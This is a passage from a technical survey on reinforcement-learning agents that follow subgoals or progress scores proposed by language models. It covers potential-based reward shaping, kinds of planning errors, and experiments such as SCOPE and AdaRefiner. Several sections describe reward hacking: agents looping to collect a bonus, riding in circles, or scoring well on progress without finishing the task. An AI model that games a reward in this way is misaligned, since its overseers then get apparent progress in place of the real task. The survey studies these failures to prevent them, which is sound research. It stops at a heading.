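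| **Learned classifier:** a network trained on pictures of open and closed doors | The agent stood close to every open door in the pictures. It learns to stand close to closed ones. | All the pictures were taken in daylight, so the network misses doors opened at night. The agent learns to leave doors alone after dark. |
| **Asking the language model** | The caption says "wood" without an amount, so the model accepts one piece when the subgoal was three. The agent learns to stop at one. | The caption mentions thirst only while the agent is thirsty. After a drink, the model sees nothing about water and answers "continue". The agent learns that drinking earns nothing. |

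False positives are often more harmful than false negatives, because RL trains the agent to find the easiest way to earn reward. If random behaviour triggers a false positive once in a thousand steps, the agent can learn to spend most of its time triggering it. A test that misses half of all completions at random is less harmful, because completing the subgoal is still the best way to earn the bonus.

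In a pilot experiment by Hounwanou and colleagues, consistent false negatives kept the policy on the first step of its plan. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. Qwen-2.5, a language model with 14 billion parameters, wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", while the completion test looked for phrases such as "unlock the door". The test registered no completed subgoals in three training runs of 30,000 steps each.

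The agent succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for the same RL algorithm without a language model. That difference is weak evidence, because the results varied widely between runs and the task normally takes about 500,000 steps to learn. Asking the language model to judge completion might have solved the wording problem, but it would have required a query at every step, which was too slow on the researchers' hardware.

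Systems also differ in how they keep track of the current subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues' system moves to the next subgoal on its list after completing one and does not go back unless the language model revises the plan. In PRM4RL, GPT-4o writes a function that works out the current subtask from the current state. If the robot drops an object, the function can return to "grasp object" at once. Such a function works only if the state shows what the agent has done. An agent's position, for example, doesn't reveal whether it has already searched another room.

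### When bonuses pay better than the task

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour even when the test for subgoal completion is perfect. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a table and then press a button. Completing the task earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The robot can put the cup on the table with its fourth action and press the button with its tenth. The designer adds a bonus of 1 each time the cup reaches the table. Lifting the cup and putting it back takes two actions, and there is no time limit, so the robot can keep collecting the bonus instead of pressing the button.

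RL algorithms usually value later rewards less, multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, the robot's two options are worth:

- **Finish the task:** 0.99³ × 1 + 0.99⁹ × 10 = 10.1
- **Keep lifting and replacing the cup:** 0.99³ + 0.99⁵ + 0.99⁷ + … = 48.8

The best policy under this reward never presses the button. Reducing the bonus to 0.2 would not be enough to change that.

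ELLM rewards each goal only once per episode, and Fan and colleagues' system rewards only the first completion, which prevents this loop. But a one-time bonus can still lead an agent to pursue a useless subgoal. A detour of five actions before pressing the button would reduce the value of the task reward by only about 0.45, so a bonus of 1 would make the detour worthwhile.

The problem has occurred in practice. Klassen's slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) cite a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

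### Potential-based shaping

The solution is to take the reward back when the agent undoes its progress. A potential function Φ(s) gives every state a score for how promising it is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the task's reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent uses for the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that this extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged for any choice of Φ. They also showed that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original, could change the best policy in some environment.

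To see why, add up the extra rewards over three steps, discounting each one:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. A sum that collapses in this way is called telescoping. Over N steps,

total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), because it is already in that state when it chooses its first action. If the episode never ends and Φ is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. The same argument works from any state s, so the long-term value Q(s,a) of every action a falls by the same amount, Φ(s). If three actions are worth 5, 3 and 2 and Φ(s) is 4, their new values are 1, −1 and −2, and the first is still the best.

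In the cup example, let Φ be 1 while the cup is on the table and 0 otherwise. Putting the cup down now earns 0.99, and lifting it earns −1. After discounting, these rewards cancel exactly, so repeating the cycle forever is worth 0. Finishing is worth 9.1, as it was before the designer added the extra rewards.

When an episode ends, the last potential does not shrink to zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. One has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. On the final move, the agent compares 100 + 10γ with 1,000γ, so it prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.1. Setting Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out, fixes this.

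### When the subgoal changes

A system with several subgoals needs a potential Φ(s,g) that depends on both the state s and the current subgoal g. The terms then cancel only if the system handles each change of subgoal correctly.

Suppose an agent has just picked up a key. Its progress score is 1 for "pick up the key" and 0.2 for the next subgoal, "unlock the door". If the system uses the old subgoal to calculate the reward for this step, it adds γ × 1. On the next step it subtracts only 0.2, the score for the new subgoal. After discounting, the agent keeps γ × 0.8. This extra reward acts as a bonus for completing the subgoal, and if the agent can get the same subgoal again, the loop from the cup example can occur again.

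Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential may change during learning, and need never settle down, as long as each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there. For subgoals, this means using

F = γΦ(s′,g′) − Φ(s,g),

where g′ is the subgoal that is active after any switch. If a language model supplies the scores, the system should also store each one. Asking about the same state twice could produce two different answers, which would not cancel.

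The correct formula can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal. If the progress score was 0.9 just before the agent picked up the key, the reward for picking it up is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.70. The best policy is still the same, but the penalty can discourage the agent early in training.

A potential that also counts finished subgoals avoids this. If the agent has finished m of K subgoals and made progress p on the current one, the potential is Φ = (m + p)/K. With K = 3, picking up the key now raises the potential from 0.30 to 0.40 and earns about +0.10. Ng, Harada and Russell used a similar potential in a grid world where the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. PRM4RL also combines progress on its subtasks into a single score for the whole task.

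### A language model's progress score as the potential

Hounwanou and colleagues propose asking a language model how close the agent is to completing its current subgoal, on a scale from 0 to 1, and using the answer as Φ. Their paper supports its claims in different ways:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The scores do not change the best policy, however wrong they are | A proof, and a calculation on a problem with three states |
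| The language model can plan grid-world tasks | A test on 20 tasks, in which the plans covered 54.8% of the reference subgoals |
| The parts of the system work together | The pilot, which ran without software errors but never registered a completed subgoal |
| The scores speed up learning | No evidence yet, because the pilot ran without them |

The researchers switched off the scores in the pilot because querying the model at every step would have taken weeks.

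The proof also needs a correction because both it and the published algorithm use F = γΦ(s′,g) − Φ(s,g), with the old subgoal in both terms, so the terms of the sum do not cancel when the subgoal changes. The guarantee holds only while the subgoal stays the same, and extending it to a whole plan requires Devlin and Kudenko's version. The proof also assumes that episodes never end. In tasks that do end, Φ must be zero at the final state.

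In the three-state calculation, the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, including one 10 to 20 times as large as the task's reward, but the calculation doesn't test either condition. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the value of the best policy fell from 0.90 to 0.71. The new value matches the telescoping formula for a two-step route with γ = 0.9 (0.90 + 0.9² − 1) and shows that the final state kept its potential.

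The test probably understates the quality of the plans, because it counted a subgoal as covered only if the plan used at least half of the reference's main words. But the plans were also long, averaging eight subgoals compared with about 3.6 in the reference.

PRM4RL provides better evidence that progress scores can help. GPT-4o writes the progress function as code before training, so the system doesn't need to query the model while the agent learns. In two of the harder robot tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded almost every time, while the competing methods' success rates stayed below 15%. One competitor, an adaptation of ELLM, used the same subtasks and embeddings but rewarded the agent only for completing each subtask. This comparison suggests that frequent rewards for partial progress account for much of PRM4RL's advantage.

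The form of the reward mattered too. When the agent received Φ itself as its reward, its success rate rose at first and then fell, even as its reward kept increasing. It had learned to score well on progress without finishing the task. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful uses of RL in robotics have used direct rewards like this, which lack the guarantee.

Language models appear to be better at comparing progress than at measuring it. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on household tasks and school science experiments in text-based worlds. When comparing two situations, the models correctly identified the one that was further along 92.5% of the time. They placed a situation correctly on a list of milestones 74.7% of the time, compared with 15% to 20% by chance. The milestones came from a successful expert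 attempt at each task, so the method needs a demonstration.

Zhao and colleagues then used the milestone scores to train language model agents. They deliberately gave up the guarantee by discounting future rewards more steeply than the shaping formula assumes, so the intermediate potentials no longer cancel and an agent earns more for making progress early. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with a reward for the final outcome alone. However, their method also gave each action its own credit, while the outcome-only method gave every action in an attempt the same credit, so the comparison does not show whether giving up the guarantee helped.

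### Background knowledge as a potential

A potential does not have to be about one task. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge*, asked a language model what counts as sensible behaviour in an environment, without saying what the agent would have to do there. They first recorded a novelty-seeking agent and described short clips of its behaviour in words. They then turned the language model's responses into potentials in three ways:

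| Version | What the language model does | What Φ is |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Writes a Python function and revises it over 20 rounds | The function's output |
| Preferences | Chooses the better of two five-step clips | The output of a network trained to match these choices |
| Goals | Suggests goals that suit each clip | The highest similarity between the agent's recent history and the goals from the three most similar clips |

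Agents had to find objects on maps up to 30 cells wide in Minigrid, the collection of grid worlds that Hounwanou and colleagues also used. All three versions generally learned faster than four novelty-seeking methods. They kept this advantage when the target was a key or a purple object, although the recordings came from tasks with no such targets. When the agent had to visit two objects in order, the novelty-seeking methods hardly learned, while the new methods could solve the task.

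Zhang and colleagues also trained separate agents on individual Crafter achievements. They left out the code version because the agent sees images. The other two versions learned faster on most achievements, with a clear gain on making a wooden pickaxe. The paper reports these gains as learning curves averaged over five runs and gives no overall figure.

The novelty-seeking agent trained for five million steps to produce the recordings, more than the two million steps at which Zhang and colleagues compared performance on different map sizes. The method therefore saves experience only if enough later tasks use the same recordings. In Crafter, the recorded agent also trained on the game's reward for achievements, so the recordings were not entirely independent of the later tasks. Recordings of random play were good enough for Minigrid but less useful for the pickaxe task, probably because random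 play rarely includes the necessary steps.

### How a wrong potential slows learning

The guarantee applies to the best policy but doesn't cover how long the agent takes to find it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for common RL methods, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. An agent given a wrong potential therefore starts with wrong estimates, which it has to correct through experience.

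For example, suppose Φ gives a dead end a value of 0.9 when its true value is 0.1, and the correct route has a value of 0.5. If each visit corrects 10% of the remaining error, the agent needs seven visits before the dead end looks worse than the correct route. A dead end with many states takes many more visits, because the agent has to correct its estimate for each state.

Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true value of each state as the potential Φ in a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, the best action always earns a shaped reward of zero, and worse actions earn less. When the agent's initial estimates were all 1, every action it tried looked worse than the untried ones, so it kept trying others. When they were all −1, a poor action could look better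 than the untried ones. The agent did not learn the task within 100,000 steps in either case, but it learned quickly when the estimates started at or just above zero.

Discounting can also make the shaping reward F negative for a small step forward. If Φ is positive, F is negative whenever the potential rises by less than Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ. With Φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, any improvement smaller than about 0.005 earns a negative reward. A language model that rounds its scores to the nearest tenth would often give the same score before and after a step, and F would then be −0.005. Adding a constant to the potential can correct this, but it can also create a large reward or penalty when the episode ends.

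In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured the effect of wrong potentials on simulated robots. A small vision-language model chose which of two images was closer to the goal, and a network learned a potential from those choices. In four tabletop tasks, the model's accuracy was between 48% and 59%, and it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Shaping still made learning faster than the sparse task reward alone, although only slightly in the two tasks where accuracy was no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko used the same kind of judgments as a direct reward, agents settled on worse policies in some tasks.

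Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each level to open a door. Agents learned faster when at least 60% of the choices were correct. When fewer than 50% were correct, they learned more slowly at first than with the sparse reward alone. But they all learned the task eventually, even when every choice was wrong, and ended up ahead of those with only the sparse reward. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential may have made the agents explore more. That may not happen in a longer task, where an agent steered away from the goal might never reach it by chance.

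## What wrong proposals do to learning

Müller and Kudenko's agents learned to open a door even when every judgement behind their extra reward was wrong. Agents that must pursue a subgoal are less protected from such errors. If a policy is rewarded only for reaching the current subgoal, and that subgoal is wrong, the reward gives it no signal about the real task. The harm depends on the kind of mistake and on how closely the agent has to follow the proposal.

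### Kinds of error

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes two failures of a Minecraft agent that followed a language model's plans. One subgoal was to mine stone with its bare hands, which has no effect in the game; the agent needed to make a pickaxe first. The other was to gather wood in a desert, where this was impossible, and the agent searched until time ran out. The table sorts such errors into six kinds.

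| Error | Example | Likely effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible here | Gather wood in a desert | The agent never succeeds, and loses time until the system gives up on the subgoal |
| Possible but irrelevant | Check the door after picking up any object | The agent learns the subgoal well and wastes steps on it |
| In the wrong order | Mine stone, then make a wooden pickaxe | The agent fails at something that would have worked later |
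| Missing | A plan for mining stone that never mentions a pickaxe | The agent has to find the missing step by chance, with no reward for it |
| Too vague | "Get planks", when the recipe takes six | The completion test passes too early, and the next subgoal starts without enough material |
| Beyond the agent's present skill | "Defeat the zombie", for an agent that has never hit one | The agent fails for now, but practice may fix this |

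The same proposal can belong in different rows at different times. "Mine iron" comes too early for an agent without a stone pickaxe. It is beyond the skill of an agent that has the pickaxe but can't yet find its way to iron, and it is impossible if the world has no iron within reach.

*HIPIF* (2026) points out that an attempt at a task can succeed despite a failed subgoal, so rewarding the attempt also rewards the bad subgoal. Its method for training language model agents by RL subtracts reward for subgoals that name absent objects, and for subgoals that end in a message such as "Nothing happens" during a successful attempt. It also penalises an agent that repeats an action under the same subgoal and keeps getting the same result.

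These penalties would not catch a missing subgoal, because there is nothing to penalise. ELLM's agents coped with suggestions that were wrong about a third of the time, but they got no reward for making the wooden pickaxe because the model never suggested it. Sometimes the model lacks the information to supply the missing subgoal, as when SAMA could not locate the holes in FrozenLake. Irrelevant subgoals, such as the dead ends in the maze plans that Gu and colleagues collected, are easier to spot on a map.

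### How failures compound

If an agent achieves each of n subgoals with probability p, and failures are independent, it completes the whole sequence with probability pⁿ. With six subgoals, a 90% success rate on each gives a 0.9⁶ = 53% chance of completing the sequence, and a 95% rate gives 74%. To complete the task nine times out of ten, the agent would need a 98.3% success rate on every subgoal.

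The probability p is the chance that the language model proposes a correct subgoal and the agent carries it out. If the model gets 95% of subgoals right and the agent carries out 95% of those, p is about 90%.

Failures are rarely independent, and the dependence can raise or lower the agent's overall success rate. If the same 10% of worlds caused every failure, the agent would complete 90% of its tasks, rather than the 53% expected if failures were independent. But a half-finished subgoal can leave the agent in a situation it has never practised, which makes the next failure more likely. Retries help a great deal when failures are due to chance, but not when a subgoal is impossible. One independent second attempt at each subgoal raises p from 90% to 99%, and success over six subgoals from 53% to 94%.

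In some systems, bad subgoals cause only a small share of failures. *Multi²* (2026) sorts the failures of a two-level agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Wrong or poor subgoals accounted for two of 54 failed episodes on familiar kinds of task and four of 68 on unfamiliar ones. Most of the others failed in execution. Common sense helps a language model plan household chores, though, so bad subgoals could cause a larger share of failures in other domains.

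### SCOPE and its renamed items

In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) directly measured how much wrong subgoals hurt performance by corrupting the subgoals of a working system. They used TextCraft, a text-only version of Minecraft's crafting. The agent receives a target item and a list of recipes, then types commands to fetch raw materials and craft things from them. It earns a reward only for the finished target.

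SCOPE needs a large stock of examples. Lu and colleagues generated 500,000 runs with a program that worked out the best sequence of actions for each target from the recipes, then mixed in random actions at a rate of 10%. They held back 1,000 runs for validation and 1,000 for testing. Training has four stages:

1. A language model reads 50 of the runs and writes two Python functions. One cuts any run into pieces that each end at a subgoal, and the other tests whether the agent has reached a given subgoal. SCOPE does not use the language model again.
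2. A small network, the worker, learns to imitate the actions in each piece, with the subgoal as an input.
3. The worker practises subgoals in a learned simulation of the game. It trains only on attempts that reach the subgoal, and gives more weight to each action in a short attempt.
4. A second small network, the manager, learns to reproduce the sequences of subgoals. It then practises choosing subgoals for the trained worker, and learns from the attempts that produce the target item.

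For a birch trapdoor, the language model's function produced three subgoals: one birch log, six birch planks and one trapdoor. A log makes only four planks, so the worker has to fetch a second log without a subgoal for it. A hand-written version left fewer gaps by taking its subgoals from the full inventory after each crafting step in the example run.

Lu and colleagues then replaced a share of the item names in the subgoals with other items' names, chosen at random and kept the same throughout training and testing. The table gives success rates on the target items:

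| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Hand-written subgoals | 0.58 |
| The language model's subgoals | 0.56 |
| No subgoals | 0.28 |
| A fixed list of achievable subgoals, with no manager to adapt it | 0.24 |
| The language model's subgoals, 25% of item names replaced | 0.09 |
| The language model's subgoals, all item names replaced | 0.02 |

The difference between 0.58 and 0.56 is well within chance for 1,000 test tasks, so the gaps in the language model's subgoals had little effect on success. Leaving out the quantities lowered success more clearly, and naming the wrong items lowered it far more. When a quarter of the item names were wrong, the agent did much worse than an agent with no subgoals.

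The way SCOPE uses its completion test probably explains why. After the replacement, the test checks for the wrong item, so a worker that makes the item the task needs fails its subgoal. In stage 3, the worker learns nothing from that attempt. In stage 4, the manager's simulation returns to the state before the failed attempt, so the useful item is lost.

Failures also compounded. With 25% of the names replaced, the worker reached 29% of its subgoals. At that rate, it would reach two in a row 8% of the time, close to the measured 9%. With all the names replaced, workers reached 5% of subgoals, which would give 0.25% for two in a row, but the agent made 2% of its targets, so its few successes must have clustered in particular tasks. Lu and colleagues also found that workers made most of their errors when an earlier subgoal had gone wrong and left them with an unusual inventory.

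SCOPE's standard version compares well with systems that consult a language model throughout the game. ADaPT, a planner of that kind, scored 0.52 with GPT-3.5 and 0.58 with GPT-4o. But SCOPE learned from half a million runs by a program that could already make everything, so its result shows that subgoals can organise such examples, but not that they help an agent discover a solution.

### Degraded advice that still helped

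Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, also deliberately damaged a language model's guidance, but their agents learned anyway. The task, from Minigrid, is to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. The agent is rewarded only at the end. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a set of rules that solves the task through eight sub-skills, such as walking to the key. Kadkol and Wong then replaced one or two of the sub-skills with random actions.

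Their method turns the damaged rules into a starting point for an ordinary RL agent:

1. A network learns to imitate the rules from 200 episodes, seeing only what the agent will see.
2. This network plays 200 more episodes, and a second network learns V(o), the discounted reward that follows each observation o on average.
3. The agent starts with Q(o,a) = V(o) for every action a. It therefore begins with an idea of which situations are promising, but no preference among actions.
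4. The agent trains on the task's own reward. At first it follows the rules a quarter of the time, acts at random a quarter of the time, and otherwise chooses for itself. Over the first fifth of training, the first two shares fall to 2.5% each.

An agent without advice earned almost nothing in the same training time. The others did as follows, averaged over five runs:

| Sub-skill replaced by random actions | Return of the rules alone | Return of the trained agent |
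|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key, or opening the door | About 0.88 | About 0.9 within roughly 500,000 steps |
| Walking to the door | About 0.56 | Similar, after a short delay |
| Finding the box | About 0.2 | Similar, but only near the end of training |

The slowest of the ten versions with two damaged sub-skills, walking to the door and finding the box, levelled off at around 0.6.

This damage was milder than SCOPE's in several ways. At least six of the eight sub-skills still worked perfectly, and random actions beside a door will sooner or later open it. The damaged rules also never sent the agent after the wrong object. In an earlier test of a different training method, Kadkol and Wong hand-wrote a bad set of rules that reacted only to the cell straight ahead and could have the agent try the door before fetching the key. Agents that learned from those rules levelled off at a return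 of about 0.1.

### Explaining the difference

SCOPE's worker must follow its subgoals, while Kadkol and Wong's agent uses its advice mainly to estimate values. Kadkol and Wong tested this difference by also training agents directly on the actions that the damaged rules took. These agents started well because they copied the rules, but further training overwrote the copied behaviour before they had learned anything better. Their returns fell almost to zero between 500,000 and one million steps, while the agents that started from values never collapsed. By two million steps, the copying agents had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7, even with just one damaged sub-skill.

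Wiewiora's result helps explain this, because starting every action's value at V(o) is equivalent to potential-based shaping with V as the potential. The equivalence is only approximate for a neural network.

Obedience was also costly in Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning*. Small Qwen models advised agents that were learning two navigation tasks in BabyAI. A controller asked for advice only when it expected a gain, and checked the suggested action against the agent's own value estimates before using it. With the smaller of two advisers, the average returns over 20 runs were:

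| Use of advice | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0.124 |
| Ask at nearly every step and obey | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| Ask rarely and check | 0.122 | 0.116 |

Agents that always followed the advice did worse than agents that received none. Occasional advice helped on the first task and made no clear difference on the second. The controller's choice of when to ask contributed little, since asking the same number of times early in training worked about as well. When Shihab and colleagues corrupted half of the advice, the check meant to filter out bad suggestions still let through about 47% of the corrupted ones and only 65% of the correct ones, and agents did slightly better without the check.

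The systems also differ in how they use the task's own reward. Kadkol and Wong's agent learns from it throughout, while in SCOPE only the manager does. This was not enough to restore SCOPE's performance after the renaming, because the manager can act only through a worker that has learned to pursue the wrong items.

Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, keep the task reward in force and let the advice fade. Their agent updates its policy using

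Ã = ηA + ξU,

where A is how much better an action did than the agent expected from the task reward, and U is how closely the action matches stored advice from a language model. During training, η rises to 1 and ξ falls to 0. Late in one experiment, Nourzad and Joe-Wong switched to a language model that gave worse advice and turned off the filter for unreliable suggestions. Learning slowed and the final return dropped slightly. The test was an easy one, since the advice had little weight by then. When they changed the model from the start, the effect was much larger. Gemma 3 recommended checking the door after every pickup, and agents that began with its advice performed poorly.

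*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that fits these results. If advice affects only which actions the agent tries, and the agent still learns from the task reward, the advice doesn't change what the learning converges to. The advice reliably speeds up improvement as long as it is better than the agent's current policy. Almost any sensible advice is better than an untrained agent's policy, but less of it is as the agent improves, which is a good reason to phase it out gradually.

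An agent also needs some way to depart from a proposal, because it can fail at a subgoal even when the subgoal is achievable. In SCOPE, agents that followed a fixed list of achievable subgoals succeeded 24% of the time. Agents given the same kind of subgoals succeeded 58% of the time when a manager could replace the ones they failed at.

Being free to depart from a proposal doesn't help an agent that never tries the alternative. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this with small language models trained on nine million puzzle games. In most games a key opens a chest, though it sometimes jams. In a few, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. For the most reliable locks, switching to the hammer is the better choice after two failures. The researchers then used RL to reward the models for solving the puzzles.

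Nine of ten runs learned the switch when the training games had shown it in one of every 23 such decisions and the algorithm compared attempts in small groups. None of 90 runs learned it when the games had shown it in at most one of every 232. In those runs, RL made the switch even rarer because the key kept earning rewards.

The algorithm compares several attempts at the same puzzle, so a group can teach the switch only if at least one attempt makes it and wins. If a group has N attempts and each has a probability q of doing so, the expected number of useful groups is

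Σ [ 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ ],

summed over all groups. About 35 useful groups gave a run an even chance of learning the switch, and about 80 gave it a 90% chance. Suppose 320 groups of 16 attempts involve a changed lock. If q is 1%, about 48 groups will be useful, and the run will probably learn. If q is 0.1%, only about five will be, and it probably won't. More practice can make up for a low q. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that none had learned before.

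These experiments concern single actions, so they are only an analogy for subgoals. But they suggest why Kadkol and Wong's agents recovered. A quarter of those agents' early actions were random, and any that led to the box earned the task's reward. A SCOPE worker, by contrast, gets no credit for making the right item by accident.

The three explanations are hard to separate completely because the errors also differed. Random actions tend to cancel out over many attempts, while SCOPE's replaced names were wrong in the same way every time. None of these experiments gave consistently wrong goals to an agent that was free to ignore them and still learned from the task reward.

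### How reliably language models plan

The harm also depends on how often proposals are wrong, and planning tests show that this error rate has changed quickly. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models on 360 new problems of eight types, such as stacking blocks and routing deliveries. Some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each prompt contained the complete rules, and a program checked every plan. In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced the names of all objects, actions and relations.

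| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Many of the systems that pair language models with RL agents used models of the GPT-3.5 generation, so their error rates are a poor guide to how newer models perform. Results also vary widely by type of problem, which the totals don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems of one type, but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes and can easily get one permanently stuck.

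Random strings are a fairly mild disguise. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tested QwQ-32B, an older open model, on *Blocksworld*, a standard block-stacking puzzle, using many sets of new names. The model solved 96% of puzzles with the normal names and between 5% and 47% with most of the others. It did worst when the new names suggested a different activity that made sense, such as gardening. With random strings, it recognised the puzzle and translated the names back. Gemini 3.1 Pro also recognised four of the eight problem types despite their random strings, although it lost only seven problems in total on the four it didn't recognise.

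A language model may keep proposing plans even when it can no longer plan reliably. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed a growing share of the terms in Blocksworld. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed, but the model never declined to answer. Instead, it produced more malformed plans and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 34% of puzzles with normal names and none of those with misleading or random names. A different model, working with a program that checked its plans, solved at least 77% of each version.

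*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Larger models, and models that reasoned step by step, were better at judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. They were hardly better at judging whether a state can be reached at all, or which steps every successful plan must include, such as making a wooden pickaxe to get stone. Models may therefore still miss subgoals after they have stopped suggesting actions that are currently impossible, though this could be different for models larger than those tested.

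All these tests include the rules. A model that proposes subgoals often has to guess them, and a wrong guess leads to a bad plan even if the model is good at planning. According to *WALL-E 2.0* (2025), a table can require two diamonds in Mars, the altered version of Crafter. Any plan that begins with a table is then in the wrong order.

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of hidden rules in Minigrid. The key that matched the door's colour did not open it, and the key that did changed without warning halfway through. Claude Haiku 4.5, relying on its expectations, solved about half of the episodes when the other rules were mostly normal, but between 0% and 2% in two harder versions. One of them included a rule that the agent could lift a box only when the door was shut and its hands were empty. When the same model worked with a system that tested and revised its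 beliefs, it solved between 62% and 95% of episodes in the harder versions, so its low scores came mostly from acting on untested expectations.

### Biased and harmful goals

A goal can be achievable and well timed and still do harm. A household robot told to clear a table could do so by throwing away someone's medicine. Shihab and colleagues warn that a language model's advice can contain social bias or unsafe instructions, and that prompts can expose private information. They recommend logging queries and human overrides, sending the model as little data as possible, and keeping a safe policy to fall back on. They did not measure how often harmful advice occurs or test these safeguards against it.

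Filters for useless subgoals offer little protection against harmful ones. Shihab and colleagues' check compares the value of an advised action with that of the agent's alternatives, so a harmful action that the task rewards would pass. HIPIF's penalties would not apply to the medicine goal either, because the medicine is on the table and the robot can pick it up. Catching such a goal requires a separate test of whether its outcome is acceptable.

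## Correcting proposals with feedback and knowledge of the environment

Many wrong proposals come from missing information. The language model may have no record that the last attempt failed, may miss a fault in its own plan, or may never have learned a rule of the game. Researchers fill these gaps by reporting the outcome to the model, having another model or a program check each proposal, and supplying facts about the environment.

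### Reporting what happened

The simplest feedback names the subgoal that failed. To replan, Hounwanou and colleagues' system fills in a template with the original task, a caption of the current state and the failed subgoal. The model has to infer the cause of the failure from these. SAMA's reflection step goes further by checking whether the subgoals or their assignment were at fault.

Such a report comes only after the whole subgoal has failed. *As Expected?* (2026) describes a check on single actions. The language model predicts an action's result, and a verifier compares the prediction with what the agent observes. A mismatch interrupts the plan, so later steps don't build on the error. The check skips actions that only gather information, which saves many queries.

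Unlike feedback in a prompt, the training penalties in *HIPIF* change the model itself, making it less likely to propose failed subgoals again.

### AdaRefiner

An early system also reported how closely the agent had been following its subgoals. Zhang and Lu (2023), in *AdaRefiner*, placed a small language model, the adapter, between a Crafter agent and GPT-4. It works as follows:

1. SentenceBERT embeds the latest subgoals g and the agent's recent history τ. The cosine similarity of the two embeddings is the "comprehension score", l = cos(E(g), E(τ)).
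2. The adapter, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, reads the score, the observation and the past subgoals. It writes a short analysis of the player.
3. GPT-4 reads this analysis and suggests the next subgoals. Steps 2 and 3 happen once every 20 game steps.
4. The policy takes the embedded subgoals as an input and trains on the game's reward with PPO, a standard RL algorithm.
5. Every 1,000 steps, the adapter trains on its own past analyses, each paired with the score that followed it.

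In one example, the agent could see a cow and had the subgoals "eat cow", "collect stone" and "place stone". Its comprehension score was only 0.131. The adapter inferred that the agent was probably at an early stage of learning and requested more detailed guidance. GPT-4 then suggested "find cow", "move to cow" and "eat cow".

After five million steps, AdaRefiner's Crafter score was 28.2%. The Crafter score was 18.7% when the system rounded the comprehension score to 0 or 1, 13.4% without the comprehension score, and 9.6% without the adapter. Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 reduced the Crafter score less, to 23.4%. Zhang and Lu judged 83.8% of the final guidance reasonable and 3.4% impossible in the game.

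It is less clear why the score helps so much. It measures resemblance rather than comprehension, so a low score can mean either that the agent can't follow good subgoals or that the subgoals are too poor for any agent to follow. The adapter also trains on every past analysis, regardless of the score that followed, so the procedure doesn't directly favour advice that worked.

### Whether models can check their own plans

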